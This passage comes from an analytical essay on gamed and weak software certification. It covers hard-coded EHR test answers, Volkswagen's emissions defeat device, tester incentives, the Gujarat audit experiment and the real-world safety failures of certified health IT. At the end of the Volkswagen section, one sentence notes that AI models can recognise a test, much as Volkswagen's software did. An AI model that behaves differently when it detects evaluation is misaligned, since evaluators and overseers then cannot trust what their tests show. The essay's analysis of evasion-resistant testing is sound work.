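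These figures assume that the tester draws each code independently, that every code is equally likely to be drawn, and that the vendor cannot predict or influence the draw. The calculation holds even if missing codes cluster, for example because a developer left out all the liquid medicines, as long as the tester draws from the whole vocabulary. It would not hold if the tester took all 20 codes from one category. The formula also allows the same code to be drawn twice, but this makes little difference with 10,000 codes.

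The tester also chooses whether to make every drug equally likely to be drawn or to draw drugs in proportion to how often doctors prescribe them. A clinic would learn more about an ordinary day from the second method, but a vendor could then do well by covering only the common drugs.

Even very unreliable software will eventually pass a test if one success is enough and the tester allows unlimited retries. According to Wilson's *Complaint for Violation of the False Claims Act*, Viztek's software often failed a script five or six times in a row, and the tester set no limit on breaks. Suppose a product works on 20% of attempts. It has a 0.8⁶, or 26%, chance of failing six times in a row, so its chance of passing at least once is about 74% in six attempts and about 99% in twenty.

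The retry figures assume that attempts are independent, which is much more doubtful than assuming that random draws are. Software that lacks a function altogether will fail every attempt, but if developers can change the software during a break, its chances improve each time. It also matters whether the tester draws a new case for each retry. The vendor with sixteen typed-in codes would pass at least once in six attempts only about 1% of the time if the drug changed each time, but if it stayed the same, the vendor's developers could add the missing code during the first break.

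### Volkswagen's laboratory cars

In RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*, the health IT consultant Stanley Nachimson compared the eClinicalWorks case to Volkswagen's. Both companies had found a way to beat a predictable test, but Volkswagen's method was more sophisticated, and randomly chosen laboratory test cases might not have exposed it.

American regulators test a car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car sits on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. According to the Justice Department, people at Volkswagen realised that they could not design a diesel engine that both met the new limit on nitrogen oxides and attracted enough buyers, so engineers wrote software to recognise the test. The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the Environmental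 Protection Agency (EPA) notice of violation quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. When these matched the test, the software turned the emission controls fully on, and in normal driving it reduced them.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by testing cars on the road. European scientists had already found that diesel cars in Europe emitted four to seven times their NOx limits on average. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to know whether the same was true in the United States. It gave the university about $69,000 for the work, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

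Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three diesel vehicles, labelled A, B and C. They fitted each with portable measuring equipment and drove it over five routes in California: a highway, a mountain road and the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove Vehicle B nearly 4,000 km from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

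On the five routes, Vehicle A emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and Vehicle B emitted 5 to 20 times. Vehicle C stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit. On the long trip, Vehicle B averaged six times the limit, although it met the limit on flat stretches under cruise control.

The same two high emitters had passed in the laboratory. On the standard cycle at California's test facility, Vehicle A emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre and Vehicle B 0.016, against a limit of about 0.04. Cold starts could not explain the higher emissions on the road, because the researchers began the road tests with warm engines, which usually emit less than cold ones. They had also checked their portable equipment against the laboratory's instruments.

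The study did not establish that anyone had cheated. The researchers named no manufacturers and warned against generalising from three vehicles. The limit legally applied only to laboratory cycles, so a high reading on a mountain road did not prove a violation. But Vehicle C's results suggested a diesel could meet the limit in most ordinary driving, which made the other two vehicles' high emissions harder to excuse. The university later confirmed in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) that those two were Volkswagens.

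EPA issued its notice in September 2015. The case eventually covered about 590,000 vehicles, some of which emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Unlike the EHR vendors, Volkswagen admitted what it had done. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

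Regulators also checked cars that had been driven at least 50,000 miles, but Thompson and colleagues explained that these checks put the cars back on a dynamometer, where Volkswagen's software could detect the test again. The 2015 retest of eClinicalWorks had the same weakness because it reused the same sixteen drugs.

Krisher and Daly (2015) of the Associated Press reported that critics had called EPA's tests predictable and outdated. A week after its notice, the agency told carmakers by letter that it would add more tests, citing an existing regulation that let it test any vehicle under conditions reasonably expected in normal use (EPA, 2015). It kept the standard cycles so that carmakers could still prepare and regulators could compare cars, but it did not disclose the extra tests. "They don't need to know," said Christopher Grundler, who ran EPA's transportation office, in Good Morning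 America's *EPA expands emissions testing procedures amid VW scandal*. The agency warned that the extra tests would make certification take longer.

That regulation is one answer to the legal objection to unannounced tests. It gave carmakers advance notice of the range of conditions EPA could use, but not of which ones EPA would pick. ONC's prescribing criterion already defined a similar range, which was every drug with an RxNorm code. ONC could have written a test procedure that let testers choose from all of them.

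The Volkswagen case also differs from hard-coding. Software with sixteen typed-in codes cannot handle a seventeenth drug, so testers can expose it with a new question. Volkswagen's cars could reduce their emissions and did so whenever the software detected a test. A new pattern of speeds on the rollers might have prevented detection, but engineers could have programmed the software to recognise other laboratory conditions, such as a steering wheel that never turns. The West Virginia team avoided this problem by measuring the cars in ordinary use. Testers can face the same problem with AI models that recognise a test.

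### What random draws miss

Random draws check only the build being tested. If a vendor connects a special test build to the real RxNorm database, that build can pass all 299 draws while customers receive software that sends the wrong codes. NextGen's temporary templates might also have passed a test with random questions if the company had put enough work into them. To catch this, someone has to compare the tested version with the released one, or run the test on a customer's system.

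Random draws also test only what the tester varies. In eClinicalWorks' software, the drug interaction check could fail after a doctor customised a drug. A tester who drew hundreds of drugs at random but left each one in its standard form could have missed this failure.

A criterion may also leave out something that matters. While ONC was writing the prescribing rule, someone suggested that certified software should alert the doctor when an electronic prescription fails to go through. ONC declined, saying this was beyond the criterion's scope. A product could therefore send the right code for every drug in RxNorm, and deserve its certificate, without warning a doctor that a prescription had never reached the pharmacy.

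## Why did the testing bodies let weak products through?

The testing bodies had little reason to examine the software closely. Vendors chose and paid them, and ONC mostly asked them to follow its procedures. A weak procedure is enough to explain how a product with sixteen typed-in drug codes could pass, but not why the tester in the Viztek case passed a product after allegedly seeing signs of trickery.

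### Choosing a tester

Before the federal program, vendors had no choice of tester. The Certification Commission for Health IT (CCHIT) both wrote the criteria for EHRs and tested products against them. A federal advisory group proposed that the government write the criteria and that CCHIT compete with other organisations to do the testing.

A columnist considered that proposal in Healthcare Innovation's *CCHIT & the DMV* (2011). The columnist thought CCHIT looked too conflicted to keep the industry's confidence, and expected competition to lower prices and improve quality. But the columnist also warned that the future testers would "be tempted to choose revenue over rejection," like a local mechanic who more or less sold inspection stickers to the owners of old cars for $75.

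Paul Egerman, a member of the advisory group, told the columnist that a certificate would count the same whoever issued it. This probably increased the temptation to pass weak products. A doctor would collect the same payment whether the strictest or the most lenient tester had certified the software, so a vendor gained nothing by choosing the strict one. Testers could still compete on price, speed and convenience, but a vendor with a deadline was unlikely to choose a laboratory known for rejecting products.

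ONC authorised six bodies under its temporary program: CCHIT, Drummond Group, ICSA Labs, InfoGard, SLIGlobal and SureScripts. SureScripts never certified an EHR, so the other five certified them all, according to *The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology's Oversight* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2014). By the end of August 2013, the federal list had 3,590 certified products, 95% of them certified under the temporary program.

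The health informatics association AMIA (2010) had supported the plan to separate testing from certification. Separation means that a second body reviews the test results, but the vendor still hires and pays both bodies. For Viztek, the same company, InfoGard, did both the testing and the certification.

A tester could not work in this market without ONC's authorisation. But passing a weak product put that authorisation at risk only if somebody discovered the bad pass and ONC then acted.

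The argument so far rests on incentives. Even Wilson, the Viztek project manager who sued InfoGard, did not allege that the laboratory passed the product to keep a customer.

### What InfoGard's tester allegedly saw

Wilson's *Complaint for Violation of the False Claims Act* refers to the tester only as "PL". PL allegedly allowed Viztek unlimited breaks after repeated failures and let the company postpone a test script.

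Besides the changed version number, PL noticed on separate occasions that the program's colour scheme had changed and that items users could not move had moved. After the version number changed, she told the Viztek team that it had to complete the testing on a single version running on a single server. Wilson took this to mean she understood that Viztek had no single version that could get through the scripts. She still passed Viztek on that part of the test. By Wilson's account, she never reviewed the earlier passes or added checks to stop the company from switching versions again.

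Wilson also said she had learned that PL raised the problems with her supervisor at InfoGard, who told PL to continue. This is the weakest part of the account, because Wilson pleaded it only on "information and belief", but it matters most for judging InfoGard. If it is true, the laboratory's management was at fault, not just one overly patient tester.

No court ruled on any of this. Wilson sued InfoGard, Viztek and Konica Minolta in December 2017, alleging that InfoGard had certified the product knowing that it fell short, or in reckless disregard of that fact. Viztek and Konica Minolta settled in August 2020 for $500,000. InfoGard was not a party to the Justice Department's settlement agreement and paid nothing under it. The government released only Viztek and Konica Minolta, but Wilson agreed to release every defendant, including InfoGard, and to a dismissal that bars her from bringing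 the same claims again.

The government therefore kept any claims it might have had against InfoGard, but it treated the certifier as the party Viztek had deceived. In *New Jersey Electronic Health Records Company to Pay $500,000*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey wrote that Viztek had "misrepresented to its certifying entity" that the product complied, without naming InfoGard.

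### The Inspector General's audit

Between January and June 2012, auditors from the health department's Office of Inspector General visited ONC and the five active testing bodies, interviewed testers and reviewed the test records of 30 EHRs. They mainly wanted to know whether certified software kept patients' information secure.

The auditors found that all five bodies had met every requirement of the approved test procedures, but the procedures were weak. A product could pass with a one-character password. The procedures also did not address whether the software logged emergency access to records or changes in users' privileges.

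The HHS Office of Inspector General did find fault with the testers on other points:

- Three of the five had no procedure for re-examining products after certification, although the international standard for certifiers required one. ONC officials said they had not enforced that requirement under the temporary program.
- Four of the five had not trained their testers in the security topics that the test procedures covered.
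- One exchanged test data over a rented office's wireless network, which used an encryption method that attackers could easily break. It did not know this.
- None checked whether vendors were selling a product for the same operating system on which it had passed.

When asked about training, ONC said that all five testing bodies had passed audits by both accreditors, the American National Standards Institute and the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). But it could not produce documents showing that those audits required training in the relevant topics. ONC seems to have relied on the accreditors to judge the testing bodies without knowing exactly what the accreditors had checked.

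The auditors also pointed out that the rules did not provide for ONC to take a product off the list unless the tester had behaved improperly. This left ONC with no clear way to remove a product if its vendor had fooled an honest tester.

ONC replied that the old bodies were no longer active in that form, that certification bodies now had to carry out surveillance, and that the 2014 Edition had stronger security tests. The Inspector General was not persuaded about the tests, which still did not address password length. ONC also said that "separate entities" now did the testing and the certifying, but one company could still hold both roles, as InfoGard did in 2015 and 2016.

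The audit established that a testing body could satisfy both accreditors, follow every approved step and still certify weak software. It is limited as evidence about cheating because the auditors were not looking for hard-coding and reviewed none of the products certified under the permanent program, where most of the alleged rigging took place. They also picked the 30 products by judgement, not at random.

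### The Gujarat experiment

Vendors always chose and paid the testers in the health IT cases, so it is hard to tell from those cases whether testers would behave differently if someone else did. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state.

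Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study chose and paid a private firm to do the audit. The firm's auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water, and reported the readings to the regulator.

The rules limited an audit team to 15 plants a year, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and let the regulator disqualify an auditor who filed false reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At that price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

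The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
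- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Checking 20% of visits is likely to expose an auditor who repeatedly invents readings to at least one follow-up. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, the chance that checkers will follow up at least one of ten visits with invented readings is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

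Late in the second year, the researchers had the same colleges backcheck plants in both groups. Under the old system, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the limit for suspended particulates, a form of air pollution. In the backchecks, 59% of readings were over the limit. Auditors strongly preferred to report numbers slightly below the limit, which made a plant look compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

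| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants (percentage points) | 29 | 5 |

The last row compares the auditors' readings with backchecks of the same pollutants at the same plants. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but auditors under the new system still reported far too many particulate readings just below the limit.

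Duflo and colleagues found that the same audit firms reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. They could compare each firm with itself because some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from the new system attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, surveyors also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

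The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business despite the backchecks. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

### Would it work for software?

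Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Whether the findings apply to EHRs probably depends on which failure we consider.

The Viztek case is more promising, because a tester whose income did not depend on the vendor would have had less reason to grant a sixth attempt or to respond to a changed version number with only a scolding. But the alleged misconduct was milder than Gujarat's, because Wilson accused InfoGard of excessive patience and of not asking questions, not of inventing results. The 80% drop in the Gujarat experiment was in false numbers, so it is not an estimate of how much excessive patience would fall.

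Changing only how the tester was paid would have made very little difference in the eClinicalWorks case, because even a fully independent tester following ONC's procedure would have passed the product.

An EHR backcheck would also need new test data, and preferably a customer's copy of the product, because software with hard-coded answers would repeat them if given the same test. A pollution backcheck can use the same test because a second measurement of the chimney's actual emissions exposes an invented reading.

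Truthful audits also led to cleaner plants in Gujarat partly because the regulator was willing to act. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the sample. By contrast, at the time of the Inspector General's audit, it was unclear whether ONC could remove a bad product from its list. More honest testing might have kept some products from getting certificates, but it would have put much less pressure on vendors that already had them.

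Gujarat also had more auditors to assign, with 42 firms in the first year, while five bodies certified all the EHRs in the temporary program. Five is enough for random assignment, but each would repeatedly test products from the same large vendors. The researchers in Gujarat raised the money for the central pool themselves, so a permanent scheme would need another source, such as a fixed charge on every vendor that applies for a certificate. These obstacles all look solvable, and I think the case for separating testers' pay from vendors' choices is stronger than the case for any particular way of doing it.

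### "Not to test the final products"

Testers can reasonably say in their defence that clients and regulators hire them to carry out a defined procedure, not to detect fraud. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, has made this argument in European courts for more than a decade.

TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker. In 2010 French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. PIP's staff had cleared away the evidence of the cheap gel before TÜV's annual inspections. About 300,000 women had received PIP's implants, and roughly a quarter of the ones surgeons later removed had ruptured, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case*.

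Lawyers for victims and distributors argued that TÜV had never checked the implants, although it could have tested samples or made unannounced visits (Medical Xpress, 2013). TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, "not to test the final products", and that PIP deceived it along with everyone else. French criminal courts found that TÜV was a victim of the fraud.

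The EU's highest court accepted much of this defence. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a certifier had no general duty to examine devices or business records, or to make unannounced inspections. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that France's Supreme Court specified those steps in 2018: the certifier should inspect the devices, check the records of raw materials and visit without warning.

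French courts have struggled to decide whether TÜV had such evidence. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*, the Versailles appeal court ruled in January 2021 that TÜV did not, and so could not be blamed for failing to make surprise visits. Other appeal courts reached very different conclusions. In May 2023 the Supreme Court overturned three appeal court rulings, in whole or in part, and sent the dispute to an appeal court in Lyon.

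If a certifier has to open the invoices only when it has evidence of a problem, one that never opens them is unlikely to find anything that would oblige it to.

These rulings do not bind American software laboratories, but they are a sensible way to sort the EHR cases. The defence is strong for eClinicalWorks' original test, because the tester had to use the drugs ONC specified. It is fairly strong for NextGen, because the company allegedly concealed its helper product. There is no known warning sign that the tester ignored in either case.

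The defence is much weaker for Viztek, if Wilson's account is right. A changed version number, a new colour scheme and a string of failures are all signs that something is wrong. American accreditation rules also required more than running the script. Wilson quoted two NIST handbooks that require a laboratory to protect products under test "from modifications of any kind" and to have quality control procedures for monitoring whether its tests are valid. Letting developers rewrite the product between attempts is hard to reconcile with either requirement. InfoGard might answer that it could not protect software running on Viztek's own distant servers, but that is mainly an objection to remote testing. PL's demand for a single version on a single server suggests that she knew what the rules required.

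Sometimes a laboratory cannot even show that it followed the procedure. Ciber was the largest laboratory testing the software in American voting machines. EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that manufacturers paid for the tests. The national association of state election officials had accredited Ciber for years, but in 2006 a federal agency, the Election Assistance Commission, took over accreditation and sent its own assessor.

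In September 2006 the commission told Ciber to develop standardised tests, to stop relying on test plans suggested by the manufacturers, and to make sure it carried out all the required tests (Wilkey, 2007, *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application*). By December Ciber had made significant changes, but problems remained, and some of its written answers in January 2007 said only "TBD". Two other laboratories had received interim accreditation the previous August.

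The commission ended Ciber's application in June 2007. Its stated reason was that Ciber had not reported that key staff had left, a more mundane problem than those raised in the earlier criticism (Davidson 2007). The commission had learned of the departures when a rival laboratory announced that it had hired two former Ciber employees.

Ciber applied again under the permanent program. In December 2007 NVLAP, which also accredits the EHR laboratories, spent four days there and found twenty failures to meet its requirements. Most concerned paperwork, but the most critical was that Ciber needed to give more evidence that it could develop and validate test methods. NIST (2008) said the technical failings were consistent with those it had found at other applicants. According to the Election Assistance Commission's *Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab* (2008), Ciber revised its documents,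 won NVLAP's approval in May 2008 and regained accreditation that October, this time with the commission's staff due to observe its testing on site.

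## How well did honestly certified software work in practice?

Certified software often worked much worse in hospitals and clinics than its certificate suggested, even when nobody had cheated. In 2018, hospitals' systems caught only about two-thirds of the dangerous drug orders in a widely used safety test. Some of the faults were in the products, and others came from how hospitals had set them up, which certification did not cover.

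The studies below looked at certified products in general, and the researchers accused no vendor of rigging a test. Some of the products may still have been certified dishonestly. Greenway and NextGen, for instance, both took part in the 2014 study of data exchange. Most of the studies do not name vendors' results, so nobody can remove the suspect products and recalculate. But most of the faults they found have ordinary explanations that would apply to an honest vendor too.

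### Usability reports

Under the 2014 Edition, vendors had to attest that they had followed user-centred design, which means building software around its users' needs. They also had to run formal usability tests on eight capabilities, then submit a report that named their design process and gave the test results. The report became public once the product was certified. NIST guidelines, endorsed by ONC, called for at least 15 representative users in each test.

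Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, a health system in the Washington area, and his colleagues looked up the reports of the 50 vendors whose products the most hospitals and practices had used to claim meaningful use between April 2013 and November 2014. Medical Xpress' *Lack of adherence to usability testing standards for electronic health record products* (2015) gives the results. Nine of the 50 reports were not publicly available, although the rules required them to be. Of the other 41 vendors:

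- 34% had not stated their design process.
- 63% had tested fewer than 15 people, and only 22% had tested at least 15 people with clinical backgrounds.
- 17% had tested no physicians, and one vendor had tested no clinicians at all.
- 5% had used their own employees as test users.
- 51% had left out required details about who the participants were.

The figure of 15 users came from guidance, so a vendor that tested ten people had not necessarily broken a rule. But certification required vendors to state their design process, and about 14 were certified without doing so. Mitchell (2015) reported in *Researchers find 'tremendous' variability in the usability practices of EHR vendors* that products were receiving the government's approval despite falling short of its standards.

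A weak test script cannot explain this, because anyone can check in a few minutes, without clinical knowledge, whether a report names a design process. The certification bodies either did not read the reports carefully or did not think the omission mattered.

Ratwani's team did not show that the products with poor reports were harder to use, but other research links poor usability to risks for patients. Healthcare Innovation's *How the increased use of EHRs intersects with patient safety* describes a study that identified 557 safety incidents related to EHR usability in reports from Pennsylvania's patient safety authority and one mid-Atlantic health system. The researchers judged that 14% may have caused temporary harm and 1% may have contributed to permanent harm. Usability may also have been a factor in two deaths. In one incident, the EHR gave no warning about an allergy listed in the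 patient's record.

*Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) found that hospitals whose clinicians rated their EHR more highly also tended to score better on a drug safety test. The study covered 112 hospitals at roughly one point in time, so a third factor, such as a good IT department, may explain both the ratings and the scores.

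### Documents that passed the official check

Doctors need to send each other records that computers can read, so the receiving system can, for example, check a new drug against the patient's allergies. For Stage 2, certified EHRs had to produce patient summaries in a standard XML format called the Consolidated Clinical Document Architecture (C-CDA).

D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues (2014), in *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?*, collected 91 sample documents from 21 products, 17 of which were certified by the end of 2013. They took the fullest document from each product and examined seven of its sections, including medications and allergies, by hand and with software.

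They recorded 615 problems, or about 29 per document, even though they counted each kind of problem only once per section. Some were outright errors. One document gave the code for penicillin next to the word "codeine", and another listed a vaccine under test results. The total also includes variations that the standard allowed, such as leaving out optional information. Some of these were minor, such as the 12 different ways of writing a telephone number. The total therefore overstates the number of dangerous mistakes, but a wrong drug code could stop an automatic allergy check from working.

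The researchers also ran each document through two automated checks. The NIST validator, which was used in certification, mainly tested whether a document had the right structure. The researchers' own scorecard tested the content, including whether the drug and diagnosis codes were valid. Ten of the 21 documents passed the NIST validator without an error. Scorecard results averaged 63% and ranged from 23% to 100%. The two sets of results had essentially no correlation (R² below 0.01), so a buyer could infer almost nothing about a product's content score from whether it passed the official check.

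Several vendors said they had concentrated on passing the NIST validator and paid less attention to what doctors and hospitals needed. This is an example of Goodhart's law without fraud, because they built software to pass a test that did not measure whether the codes were right.

Almost all the vendors also said they had too few examples to work from and that the official guidance was ambiguous, which can lead an honest vendor to build the wrong thing. D'Amore and colleagues therefore proposed that every vendor be required to publish the sample documents it produced for certification, and that the certification tests check the codes.

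Vendors volunteered the documents, which described fictional patients and may have differed from those submitted for certification. Four products were uncertified, and these tended to have the most structural errors. The researchers expected real documents to be worse because they would also contain problems from thousands of separate installations. The team later said in SMART Health IT's *C-CDAs — What are they good for?* that vendors at an ONC workgroup had affirmed the findings.

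A follow-up tested more than 50 certified technologies on a newer version of the standard, and its leader wrote in Chief Healthcare Executive's *Measuring the Promises of Interoperability* that the team saw progress on many of the earlier problems. But doctors still do not routinely get the information they need. *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians* reports that in a national survey, fewer than a third of family physicians said they often received information from outside organisations automatically in their EHR. Even those who did often found it hard to locate or use. A doctor's own software is only partly responsible, since the result also depends on every other organisation that has treated the patient.

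### One product, very different hospitals

The best evidence on how certified software performs after installation comes from a test run by the Leapfrog Group, an organisation that surveys hospitals on safety. A hospital enters fictional patients into its live EHR. A clinician then places drug orders for these patients, many of them dangerous, and records whether the EHR gives a warning or blocks the order. Experts based almost all the dangerous orders on real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The score is the percentage of dangerous orders that the EHR catches.

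The test has several defences against gaming. It includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies a hospital whose system raises too many alarms about them. A hospital has six hours to finish. Leapfrog also draws a slightly different test for each hospital from a larger set of questions. ONC's prescribing test lacked similar random draws.

Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed ten years of results from 2,314 hospitals.

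| Average share of dangerous orders caught | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and drug interactions | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as age and kidney function | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drug allergy alone | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis alone | 20.4% | 33.2% |

In 2018, when nearly all hospitals had certified EHRs, the systems tested still missed about a third of the dangerous orders in a voluntary safety test. The real figure was probably worse, because hospitals that volunteer are likely to care more about safety than others, and because the researchers kept only the better score when a hospital took the test twice in a year. The improvement over time is harder to interpret, since the group tested grew from 157 hospitals in 2009 to 1,812 in 2018.

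The scores seem to matter for patients. Classen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which hospitals had about four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5% increase in score.

The EHR vendor explained only 9.9% of the variation in scores. Hospitals using the most common EHR averaged 67.4%, and those using the second most common averaged 54.5%. But for each of the nine leading vendors, at least one hospital had a perfect score, so most of the products could evidently perform well if a hospital set them up to do so.

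Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*. Most hospitals buy a separate database of drug rules that works inside the EHR and triggers its warnings. The researchers ran the Leapfrog test on one such database, Medi-Span, without installing it in an EHR and with every warning switched on. They then compared its score with those of 358 hospitals that used it between 2017 and 2019.

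With its factory settings, Medi-Span caught 94% of the dangerous orders. In 2018, the hospitals using it caught 65.7% on average, with a range of 24.2% to 100%. Hospitals caught only 22% of orders for drugs unsuitable for older patients and 81.2% of orders that could kill a patient. The factory settings caught all the orders in both categories.

The EHR vendor accounted for about 0.1% of the variation among these hospitals. Co and colleagues conclude that the choices made in configuring the drug database matter far more. Two of the five researchers work for the company that makes Medi-Span, and that company has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Their statistical model also left about 96% of the variation unexplained, and it doesn't show that configuration caused that variation. But they cite another recent study in which one group of 16 hospitals, all with the same EHR vendor and the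 same drug database vendor, had scores ranging from 26% to 89%.

Hospitals often have a good reason to switch warnings off, because doctors stop reading them if the system warns about everything. The Leapfrog test measures whether a warning appears, not whether anyone acts on it. A hospital that scores 70% with warnings its doctors take seriously may therefore be safer than one that scores 94% with warnings its doctors click past.

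Local changes can also improve a product. The factory version of Medi-Span caught only half of the orders to give a drug by a dangerous route, while hospitals caught 95.3%. Some hospitals had removed the dangerous options from the order menu. For example, they let doctors order vincristine only for injection into a vein, so nobody could order a spinal injection by mistake.

Certification would not have detected any of these differences. Classen told the University of Utah that federal regulators inspect only systems with factory specifications. Co and colleagues accept that testing every hospital's installation during certification would have been impractical. But Leapfrog's test was reaching almost 3,000 hospitals by 2024 because hospitals run it themselves. Co and colleagues expect AI tools for drug safety to vary even more between hospitals, since the tools' performance also depends on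 local data and can drift over time.

### Products that failed later checks

Ratwani's group also analysed all the public results of the certification bodies' surveillance from January 2016 to June 2019, which covered 697 products from 195 vendors. More than half of the products, 358, had at least one nonconformity, meaning that a certified capability did not meet the program's requirements. The researchers judged that 275 products, or 39.5% of the 697, had a problem that could harm a patient.

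According to MedTech Dive, the problems included laboratory results that did not import properly, wrongly recorded vaccine codes and decimal points that disappeared from drug doses. A lost decimal point can turn 2.5 mg into 25 mg. Healthcare Dive reported that the researchers could not find out whether any patient had been harmed.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 39.5% of all certified products were dangerous. Certification bodies started most of these checks because someone had reported a problem. MedStar Health's *MedStar Investigators Examine Patient Safety Issues from the EHR Surveillance Program* gives separate figures for those checks, and subtracting them from the totals gives approximate results for the random ones:

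| Reason for the check | Products checked | With a nonconformity | With possible patient harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported problem | about 653 | 352 (54%) | 273 (42%) |
| Random selection | about 44 | 6 (14%) | 2 (5%) |

The random checks are a better guide to the average product, but 44 is a small sample. The calculation also assumes that no product appears in both groups. ONC lists each version of a product separately, so one fault that persisted through several versions could count several times.

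However, surveillance misses faults that nobody reports. ONC's *Surveillance on the Certified Health IT Product List* warns that a product with no listed nonconformities may still have some, perhaps because nobody has checked it recently. The true rate of dangerous faults is therefore unknown. The reported problems were usually real, though, since more than half of the products checked after a report broke the rules.

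### The unknown queue

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a large public hospital system for military veterans. On 24 October 2020, its hospital in Spokane, Washington, became the first in the system to switch to a new EHR from Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. The software then failed to deliver thousands of doctors' orders and did not alert the doctors.

*The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the VA's Office of Inspector General, explains how this happened. To order a scan or an appointment, a doctor chose a location from a drop-down list. The software could deliver the order only if someone had already matched that location to that type of order in the underlying code, but the list also showed unmatched locations. If the doctor picked one, the software accepted the order as usual and put it in a holding area called the unknown queue, which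 hospital staff could not see.

Four days after the switch, a radiology technician reported missing orders after patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. The next day, Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders. One VA leader compared the system to a post office stuffing undeliverable mail "behind a bush". By June 2021, the number of lost orders exceeded 11,000.

VA clinicians carried out 1,286 assessments of the affected orders and identified 149 adverse events, of which they classed two as major harm, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. VA defines minor harm as no injury and no additional care, so the 54 major and moderate events matter more. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a four-week follow-up appointment for a homeless veteran who had screened positive for suicide risk. The order went to the unknown queue. Six weeks after the first appointment,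 the patient called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself and was hospitalized.

VA's deputy secretary disputed parts of the report. He argued that human error was the main reason orders went unfilled, and that the radiology orders, 77% of the total, should not have counted as unfilled. VA OIG replied that radiology staff had to deal with each of those orders, and that VA's old system would have warned the doctor and refused to accept an invalid order. Even without radiology, more than 2,500 orders had gone missing.

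Cerner and VA's project office said the queue was a function of the software. VA OIG agreed that it worked as intended but concluded that the design had harmed patients. Cerner's other customers had been discussing problems with the queue on a user forum since at least 2014. Cerner later asserted in a document that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, but that leader denied having known about it.

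Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning in February 2022. On 23 June 2022, the project's director told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 in it that morning.

Cerner's products were well established in the certification program. Of the 2,362 hospitals studied in *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds*, 546 used Cerner as their main EHR. Yet the VA Office of Inspector General found no relevant policy or standard on how an EHR should process orders.

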